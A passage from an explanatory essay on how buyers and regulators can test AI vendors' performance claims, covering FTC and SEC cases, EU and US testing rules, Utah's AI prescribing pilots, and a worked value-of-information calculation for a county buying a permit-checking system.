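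DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the service's limits.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 in March 2024. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the findings.

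These sums may be too small to deter a larger company. If a vendor thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, a $193,000 payment has an expected cost of $19,300, which a single extra sale could cover. The damage to a company's reputation may well cost more than the payment. Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, citing the administration's AI policy.

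A demonstration that is real but selective is much harder to punish. Suppose a vendor films its agent handling 10 real repair requests perfectly and leaves out the 15 it got wrong. Under US law, whether an advertisement is deceptive depends on the overall impression it gives, and the FTC's guides on endorsements say that showing one customer's exceptional result may imply that it is typical. A regulator could apply the same reasoning if the film suggested that the agent usually performs this well. But if the vendor adds the caption "selected examples", the film is probably legal, and the buyer still doesn't know the success rate. Buyers would learn it only if the vendor had to report it or someone tested the agent.

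### Requiring a test

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets testing requirements for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 9, providers must test each system against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Under Article 15, they must state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the provider tests the system and checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces, need an outside assessment if the provider hasn't followed recognized EU standards. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a vendor has already done the tests.

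Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The Commission may evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

US federal purchasing rules put more of the work on the buyer. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, in ways that reflect the results they expect in practice. An agency that can't inspect the model can still send it queries and study the answers. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies buying language models to obtain documents from the vendor, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses.

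The UK requires less. Its procurement note PPN 017, from 2025, suggests questions that public bodies can ask about a supplier's use of AI, but it doesn't require a performance test. Central government departments must also publish records of many of the algorithmic tools they use, which helps later buyers more than the department making the purchase.

A vendor that designs and scores its own test can curate it as much as a demonstration, even when the law requires the test. The threshold in Article 9 helps only if the provider sets it high enough and tests on representative cases. A regulator can prevent this curation by running its own test, as NIST does for face recognition, but it has to keep the test up to date.

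### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying staged approval. In October 2026 it let the start-up Nolla Health begin a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. The system uses photographs of the face and a structured set of medical facts to choose from preapproved treatments.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

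The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different account. It says that two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only if physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and if the system has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules a patient out. Reviews then become weekly, and later monthly, covering at least a tenth of prescriptions. The binding terms for Nolla are in the protocol attached to the state's *Agreement* with the company (2026).

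#### What failure rates could the reviews detect?

The table applies the 3/*n* rule to the pilot's numbers. It assumes that reviewers recognize every error, that the second stage ends at the 500th patient, and that a weekly sample contains 20 prescriptions.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Upper bound if none has an error | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
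|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 20 (one week's sample) | 13.9% | 18% | 2% |

If the second stage instead covers 500 further patients, the bound after 600 clean cases is 0.5%. Either way, the first two stages should reveal a common error but would probably miss one that harms 1 in 1,000 patients.

The weekly sample is better at catching a sudden decline than a rare, steady error. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 20 would include at least one error 64% of the time. A steady error in 1 of 1,000 prescriptions would take an average of about 50 weeks to appear in the sample. If the 20 were a tenth of the week's prescriptions, about ten patients would have received a wrong one by then.

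The hard stops, conditions for which the system must refuse a patient, are tested less thoroughly than the totals suggest. If 4% of 500 applicants were pregnant or breastfeeding, the system would have only 20 chances to miss one. Catching all 20 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of 14%. The state could test this more cheaply by sending the system several hundred invented patients who should be refused.

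Physicians can also miss errors, especially if they see only the information the system collected. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the system and the physician may both approve the prescription. Calling a random sample of patients a few weeks later would catch some of these cases.

These numbers are easier to accept for acne creams than for heart drugs, because most mistakes with the creams are mild and reversible. Utah excludes severe acne and oral medicines, and a severe adverse event triggers a report within 24 hours and a return to full physician review. Utah also says that it demands more evidence as the possible harm grows. A regulator overseeing a riskier drug should follow that principle rather than copy the 100 and 500.

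A system can also land on the wrong side of the 95% agreement threshold by chance. Over 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, and one at exactly 95% would fail 38% of the time. Over 500 cases, the 93% system would pass only about 4% of the time, which is a good reason to insist on "hundreds" of cases.

Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If that came from 96 agreements in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would be about 90% to 98%. The figure also needs a human comparison. If two dermatologists disagree on 6% of patients, a 4% disagreement rate with the system is no cause for concern. Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly says that companies' quarterly public reports should give both rates.

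### What Utah learned from an earlier pilot

Utah had already started a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. In January, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the system's diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time in the company's own study of 500 online consultations, which nobody had independently reviewed.

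The state's five-month results were more useful because they covered the task Doctronic was actually doing. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Overall, they agreed with about 85% of the system's decisions, and in about 6% of all cases it would have renewed a prescription too readily.

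The three percentages measure different things, so the 91% and the 99% can both be correct. But a buyer who had seen only the 99% would have expected much less work for the physicians.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had made the agreement for the pilot without consulting it, and asked for the pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in April with its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot going because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but it later removed some drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. New proposals now go to a working group of the board before approval.

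The state also tightened the rule for moving to the next phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. If it had spread the original 250 evenly over five groups, finding no errors in any one group would have ruled out only error rates above about 6%, compared with 1.2% under the new rule. According to the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were then to review renewals for another 1,000 patients, twice as many as in the acne pilot's second stage.

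### Depending on the vendor for evidence

Even a regulator with legal powers may see mainly what the vendor gives it. Utah's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants for "any evidence the product will work as intended", so they can choose their most favorable evidence. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page shows that in the renewal pilot's first months, Doctronic supplied the analyses of cases where its system and physicians disagreed. The risk ratings in those analyses ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". In the acne pilot, Nolla's chief medical adviser also belongs to the physician team that oversees the system.

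When a vendor employs the physicians who review its system, its preferences may influence close calls, such as whether a physician "agreed" with a prescription or would merely have tolerated it. This is not evidence that anyone has distorted the results, and the people who built a system often understand its failures soonest. A regulator can pay outside physicians to review a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

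Utah has some protection of this kind. It says it verifies the key figures and that outside auditors review the decision logs and test the safeguards. For consumer products, it also prefers to have its staff explore a test version alone rather than watch the company's live demonstration, because they can work at their own pace and return to anything that looks wrong.

Vendors have a fair interest in keeping their methods secret. Utah publishes each agreement but lets the company ask it to remove confidential details, provided the request is in writing and gives reasons. That works if the regulator sees the full version and the test results stay public. Where the public can't see the evidence, the regulator should say which conclusions depend on it, as METR did in its review of Anthropic.

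### How the approval rule shapes the evidence

The standard a regulator sets also affects how much evidence vendors gather. Henry and Ottaviani model a company that pays for research and gains from approval whether or not its product is good. The regulator sees all the results and wants to approve only good products.

Suppose 30 of every 100 new products are good, testing is free, and the regulator will approve any product that is at least 50% likely to be good. Each vendor tests until the probability reaches 50%, then stops and applies. Honest evidence can't change the average probability, so if a share *x* of products reaches 50% and the rest fall to zero, 0.5*x* must equal 0.3. The regulator therefore approves 60 of the 100 products, half of them poor. If it had announced a 90% standard, vendors would have kept testing, and it would have approved about 33, including all 30 good ones.

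Real tests cost money, so vendors give up before the probability falls to zero, and sooner if the standard is higher. If they give up at probability *g* and the standard is *s*, the share approved is (0.3 − *g*)/(*s* − *g*). The values of *g* in this table are assumptions.

| Standard for approval | Vendor gives up at | Good products approved, of 30 | Poor products approved, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
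| 50% | 10% | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 15% | 18 | 5 |
| 90% | 20% | 13 | 1 |

A regulator that can always ask for one more study tends to ask for too many, because the vendor pays. Vendors expect this and abandon good products early. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do better if the regulator commits beforehand to a somewhat lower standard. When studies are very expensive or delay does great harm, society may do better still if the vendor decides when to apply and the regulator can't demand more studies.

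The results assume that research is public. A vendor that can hide its failures can meet a 90% standard with a poor product, so a fixed standard also needs something like the register of tests. Utah has committed to a 95% threshold, and the state says that a company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. Its change to the Doctronic rule produces better evidence, but may also keep Doctronic's renewals under full physician review for longer than the original terms required. If regulators often changed terms like this, fewer companies might apply.

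The cost of testing falls hardest on small firms. A required test that costs $200,000 adds $20 per customer for a firm with 10,000 customers but only 20 cents for one with a million. Utah asks companies for a detailed proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, and for insurance or the means to cover claims. In return, it may cap penalties and give companies time, such as 30 days, to correct violations. This makes the risk bearable for a start-up but weakens deterrence. A regulator could instead subsidize the test without reducing penalties. A small firm with a good product may then gain most from compulsory testing, since customers who have never heard of the firm may trust an official score.

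## One purchase worked from demonstration to decision

Few products come with an official score, so most buyers decide with whatever evidence they can gather. Suppose a county wants an AI system to check the 12,000 building-permit applications it receives each year. The system either passes an application to a plan reviewer or sends it back for correction, and each wrong decision costs $400 in wasted work and delay. One percentage point of accuracy is 120 decisions, or $48,000 a year. County staff now get 84% of these decisions right. Four vendors each charge $150,000 a year, about what the county would save in staff time, so the county can compare them on accuracy alone.

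### Discounting the four claims

All four demonstrations went well. When the county asked how many attempts the vendors had made, A and B couldn't say, while C and D had published full results. The county therefore assumes a typical error of 10 points for A's and B's claims and 5 points for C's and D's. Similar systems it bought in the past averaged 80% once installed, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Shrinking each claim towards that average gives the following estimates.

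| Vendor | Claim | Assumed error | Adjusted estimate | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 10 points | 84.5% | 5.1 points |
| B | 95% | 10 points | 84.0% | 5.1 points |
| C | 93% | 5 points | 87.7% | 3.8 points |
| D | 90% | 5 points | 85.9% | 3.8 points |

C moves from third place to first. If the county had believed A's 97%, it would have expected A to reduce the cost of wrong decisions by $624,000 a year compared with its staff. On the adjusted estimate, A would reduce it by about $24,000.

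The 10-point figure is a judgement and doesn't allow for curation. If the county thinks A's claim is 5 points too high on average, A's estimate falls to 83.2%. But the 80% average may be out of date. If today's systems average 90%, A's estimate matches C's.

### What a test would be worth

A test is worth paying for only if it could change what the county buys. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies this idea to choosing among language models. In one of its calculations, missing information about quality cost roughly $35,000, and the paper concludes that better information would help more than a better selection method using the same data. In that calculation, better information showed which of the more expensive models were worth their price, so it didn't reduce spending.

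The county considers a blind test on 200 past applications drawn at random. County reviewers would decide the right answers without seeing any vendor's output. At accuracies in the high 80s percent, each score would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

The first comparison is between A and C only. On current evidence, A trails C by 3.17 points, so A's lead is μ = −3.17. The test would reduce the uncertainty about A from 5.1 points to 2.2, so A's estimate should typically move by √(5.1² − 2.2²), or about 4.7 points. The same calculation for C gives 3.3 points. The gap between A and C should therefore typically move by *s* = √(4.66² + 3.26²), or 5.69 points.

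Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2022), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in Two-Dimensions*, give the standard formula for the value of information with two options, which becomes

expected gain = μΦ(μ/*s*) + *s*φ(μ/*s*) = −3.17 × 0.289 + 5.69 × 0.342 = 1.03 points.

The test has about a 29% chance of moving A ahead of C, and when it does, A will lead by 3.6 points on average. Otherwise the county buys C, as it would have without the test. The expected gain is worth about $49,000 a year.

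Testing all four vendors raises the expected gain to about 2.2 points, or $105,000 a year. There is about a 57% chance that a vendor other than C will do best.

#### What the test would cost

Two reviewers spend 40 minutes each on every application to produce the answer key, which costs $16,000 at $60 an hour. Running the systems costs another $1,000 per vendor, so testing all four costs $20,000. The same answer key works for every vendor, so adding B and D to a test of A and C costs only $2,000.

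Published figures on evaluation costs are patchy. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, the county's 800 runs would cost about $1,500, so $4,000 leaves some room for long sets of plans. Repeating every run eight times would have raised the project's bill to about $320,000. In medicine, *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites a hospital report that put the five-year cost at $425,000 per AI tool, including labour and the service itself. According to the paper, there was no known full published accounting of evaluation, governance and monitoring costs.

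Smart Cities Dive reports that Hernando County, Florida, approved a $320,000 contract for AI plan review, so the $20,000 test would cost about 6% as much. Axios' *How Florida cities are using AI to streamline building permits* (2026) reports that the same vendor's contracts run from $50,000 to nearly $2 million. The test would cost 40% as much as the smallest contract.

#### Waiting also costs money

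The test takes six weeks. C should beat the county's staff by 3.7 points, worth $176,000 a year, so waiting six weeks gives up about $20,000. Medical researchers include this kind of loss when they value a trial. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, for example, counts the value people gain or lose while the trial runs, as well as the cost of collecting data.

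The county could also install C now and test all four vendors meanwhile. Healthcare Economist summarizes a 2007 paper by Eckermann and Willan that lists the choices as adopting without a trial, adopting and running a trial, or delaying and running a trial. Adopting early works best when the decision is cheap to reverse. If switching vendors would cost the county $30,000 in retraining and software work, and the chance of switching is 57%, the expected cost is about $17,000, slightly less than the cost of waiting. The difference is small, and the county prefers not to train its staff twice, so it waits.

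The test and the delay together cost about $40,000. The expected gain over the other 46 weeks of the first year is about $93,000, so the county goes ahead.

### From the test result to a contract

Suppose the test gives these results. Each final estimate combines the test score with the earlier estimate. The score has a weight of 82% for A and B, and 72% for C and D, whose earlier estimates were more certain.

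| Vendor | Correct out of 200 | Test score | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 163 | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| B | 182 | 91.0% | 89.7% |
| C | 172 | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| D | 173 | 86.5% | 86.3% |

B started last and is now first. A, with the most impressive claim, is probably worse than the county's own staff.

B's lead over C is not statistically significant by the usual standard. B alone was right on 20 applications and C alone on 10, so the standard error of the gap is √30/200, or 2.7 points, and B's 5-point lead is about 1.8 standard errors. The county should still buy B if everything else is equal. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) argues that a significance threshold is a poor rule here because it guards against declaring a difference where none exists, and that mistake does no harm if the two options are equally good and equally easy to install. B has about an 86% chance of being better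 than C. The county should choose C if C's discount is more than $157,000, the value of B's 3.3-point advantage.

The county offers B a one-year contract with a guarantee. The county will pay $32.50 per application and deduct $200 for every wrong decision. At 90% accuracy, the payment averages $12.50 per application, or $150,000 a year, as quoted. If each application costs B $2.50 to process, B loses money if its accuracy falls below 85%.

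A reviewer will check 25 random decisions a month, at a cost of $12,000 a year, and the two sides will settle the deductions annually. With 300 checked decisions a year, chance could easily shift the bill by about $42,000, so B may reasonably ask for a larger sample and offer to share the cost. The county can end the contract with 60 days' notice, and B must announce any version change. If B performs as estimated, its wrong decisions will cost the county about $275,000 a year less than those of county staff.

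### Seattle's test of a permit checker

The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes the city's test of CivCheck, which checks construction applications for missing documents and building code violations.

Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection on 29 past applications. CivCheck was set up to look for 55 of them and found 48, or 87%. The 95% interval is about 76% to 94%, but should probably be wider because several reasons often came from the same application. CivCheck found 53% of all 90 reasons. It also flagged four applications for lacking a site survey that staff had used their discretion to waive.

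CivCheck's verdicts matched the reviewers' final decisions on 91.7% of 1,262 checks across 57 live applications. *What early adopters are learning about AI plan review* (Nieto, 2025) reports the vendor's own claim of 97% accuracy "on code interpretation". The two figures may measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a city expecting 97% agreement with its own reviewers would have been disappointed.

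Seattle's test was not blind. CivCheck's employees ran the past applications themselves and adjusted the checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations. That is a sensible way to develop a product, but it makes the scores a less reliable forecast of performance on new applications. A final round on fresh applications, with the settings fixed, would have helped.

The work ran from March 2025 to June 2026, and another company bought CivCheck during that time. Analysis and writing took about eight of those 15 months. At the invented county's rate, waiting 15 months would mean giving up $220,000, more than two years' expected gain from its test. Seattle has more at stake than $400 an error and needed its reviewers' trust, but a county with a simpler choice should set a deadline.

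The city recommended a larger pilot limited to checking that applications are complete. It estimated that this could save up to 46 days per application if CivCheck were extended to perform every intake check and applicants fixed everything it found. With the checks in the trial, the city estimated a saving of about 25 days.

### When average accuracy is the wrong measure

In Seattle's live test, CivCheck missed a correction the reviewers wanted in 6.4% of checks and raised a needless flag in 1.9%. These are shares of all checks, most of which may have needed no correction. If 15 of every 100 checks had needed one, CivCheck would have missed 6.4 of the 15, or 43%, while still agreeing with reviewers almost 92% of the time.

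This matters most when a few errors are very serious. Suppose 60 of the county's 12,000 applications have a serious fault, such as a bedroom with no emergency exit, and missing one costs $200,000 on average. If B misses 10% of these and C misses 4%, B's misses cost $1.2 million a year and C's cost $480,000. That $720,000 difference far exceeds B's $157,000 advantage on ordinary decisions.

The 200-application test would probably include only about one application with a grave fault. The county therefore needs a separate test using applications with grave faults from several past years, just as the housing association needed a separate test for emergencies.

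It could also have a person check the exits on every plan. At ten minutes per plan, that costs $120,000 a year. If the person catches nine in ten of the faults the system misses, the remaining cost is $120,000 with B and $48,000 with C. The $72,000 difference is now smaller than B's advantage elsewhere, so B is the better choice again. This assumes the person keeps looking carefully after months of finding almost nothing.

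### When a demonstration is enough

A neighbouring county gets 300 applications a year and hears from the same four vendors. At $400 an error, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,200 a year to it, so the full $20,000 test has an expected gain of about $2,600 a year. Knowing for certain whether A or C was better would be worth only about $1,500 a year. Ignoring the delay, the full test would pay for itself within a year only for a county with more than about 2,300 applications a year.

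The smaller county should watch the demonstrations, read the published results and take a monthly subscription to C that it can cancel. If C were 10 points worse than the staff, it would make two or three extra mistakes a month, costing about $1,000. The county would probably notice within a few months, having lost much less than the price of a test. For purchases too small to need a full tender, the Open Contracting Partnership likewise recommends sticking to essentials such as standard security documents, clear service commitments and transparent costs.

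If two vendors offer free trials, the county can learn something from its ordinary work. Feit and Berman calculate how many cases to give each of two options before using the better one for the rest. For *N* cases in total, the best number for each is

*n* = √(*Nr*/4 + (3*r*/4)²) − 3*r*/4,

where *r* is the variance of a single result divided by the variance in quality between options. With accuracy around 85% and a standard deviation of 6 points between systems, *r* is about 35. The small county should therefore try each system on about 31 applications. That beats picking one of the two at random by about 2.3 points, worth $2,200 on the remaining 238 applications. A conventional significance test designed to detect a 5-point difference would need about 800 applications for each system, more than the county gets in five years.

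The formula assumes that neither system looks better before the test and that the county can find out which decisions were wrong at no extra cost. For 12,000 applications, it gives a test size of about 300 for each system, so a county with 40 times as many applications needs a test only about ten times as large.

A large buyer can also skip the test if one vendor is far enough ahead. If C had led A by 15 points with the same uncertainty, testing the two would have been worth less than $400 a year to the larger county.

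### Sharing one test among many buyers

If 40 counties with 300 applications each shared the $20,000 test, each would pay $500 for an expected gain of about $2,600 a year. Sharing would help most where buyers can't test alone. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models. The study found that 61% checked accuracy locally, and that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did so less often. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Robert Califf, when he led the US Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any single US health system could validate a clinical algorithm.

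New York's counties have begun to share evaluations of AI tools. In Route Fifty's *New York counties to roll out AI assessment tool* (2026), Westchester County's chief information officer calls it "a waste of time and effort" for each county to assess the same tools alone. Another official hopes sharing will reduce the pressure to buy whatever a department head has just seen demonstrated at a conference. By June 2026 the counties' dashboard listed 27 AI products and 20 completed evaluations, with users in 32 counties, according to CAI's *New York counties navigate AI adoption with the GovAI Trustmark dashboard*. CAI helped build the dashboard, so its praise for the results deserves some caution.

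The evaluations are mostly ratings by county officials. *GovAI Trustmark Webinar* (2026), from the New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC), lists pass-or-fail checks on cost, return on effort and security, then scores for risk, security, ease of use and the product or vendor. These ratings can show a county that a tool is awkward to use or mishandles data. To learn how often a permit checker is wrong, the county would still need to test it on applications whose correct results are already known.

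Other groups share different parts of the work. A Texas regional council has negotiated AI contracts that governments elsewhere can use without a new tender (Dallas Innovates' *NCTCOG's TXShare and Civic Marketplace Launch Competitively Bid AI Contracts*). Buyers save legal work but don't learn how accurate the products are. Members of the GovAI Coalition struggled to get vendors to fill in its fact sheet when they asked separately and had more success when they asked together, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*. But the completed forms often lack performance results, and Kuehnert and colleagues found agencies relying instead on security and management certificates, which don't cover how well a model works.

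The 40 counties could do better by pooling cases. If each contributed five recent applications with agreed answers, they would have the 200. They should share the result on every application as well as the total, so that a county with many hillside plots can look at the results for those plots separately.

A shared score is of limited use to each county because local rules differ. Nieto has heard of several places that abandoned pilots of other tools because the tools raised too many false flags or couldn't handle local changes to the code. She writes for the company that sells CivCheck, but the problem is plausible. Each county should therefore run 20 or 30 of its own applications through the tool before signing. That is too few to rank good systems but enough to identify one that can't handle the local code.

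### When the model changes within months

Value-of-information studies in medicine often count benefits over years. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, a study of a device for repairing aneurysms, counted them over ten years to allow for competing products. An AI buyer may have only a few months before the vendor replaces the tested model.

The larger county's test has an expected gain of about $8,700 a month, so it recovers the $40,000 cost of testing and waiting in a little under five months. The test would lose money if every vendor changed its model after three months and the old results were no guide to the new models. Results usually still apply in part, because a vendor tends to keep the same software and staff when it changes models. The county can also test B's new version on 100 new applications, with an answer key that would cost $8,000, or rely on its monthly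 checks if the change is small.

Because AI models are replaced often, buyers have more reason to run quick tests and sign short contracts. Frequent replacement is a weak reason to postpone buying, since next year's model will be replaced too.

### The cost of excessive doubt

The county could have excluded A and B for failing to give their attempt counts. That would have saved $2,000 in testing but given up an expected gain of about $52,000 a year, because the county had the most to learn from testing the claims it trusted least. In the invented results, it would have missed the best system. Penalizing a vendor heavily for a missing count makes sense when a buyer has no other evidence, but a buyer already paying for an answer key can afford to test a vendor it doubts.

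Pessimism about AI in general can be just as harmful. If comparable systems now average 88% instead of 80%, A and C are almost level before the test, and the expected gain from comparing them roughly doubles to two points. A county that relied on its old average would undervalue both the products and the test.

The county might also have demanded 95% confidence that a system was better than its staff before buying anything. Before the test, C had about an 83% chance of being better, so the county would have turned it down and given up $176,000 a year on average. That standard is much too strict for a permit checker that the county can switch off and whose ordinary mistakes cost $400 each, though it can be right for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.
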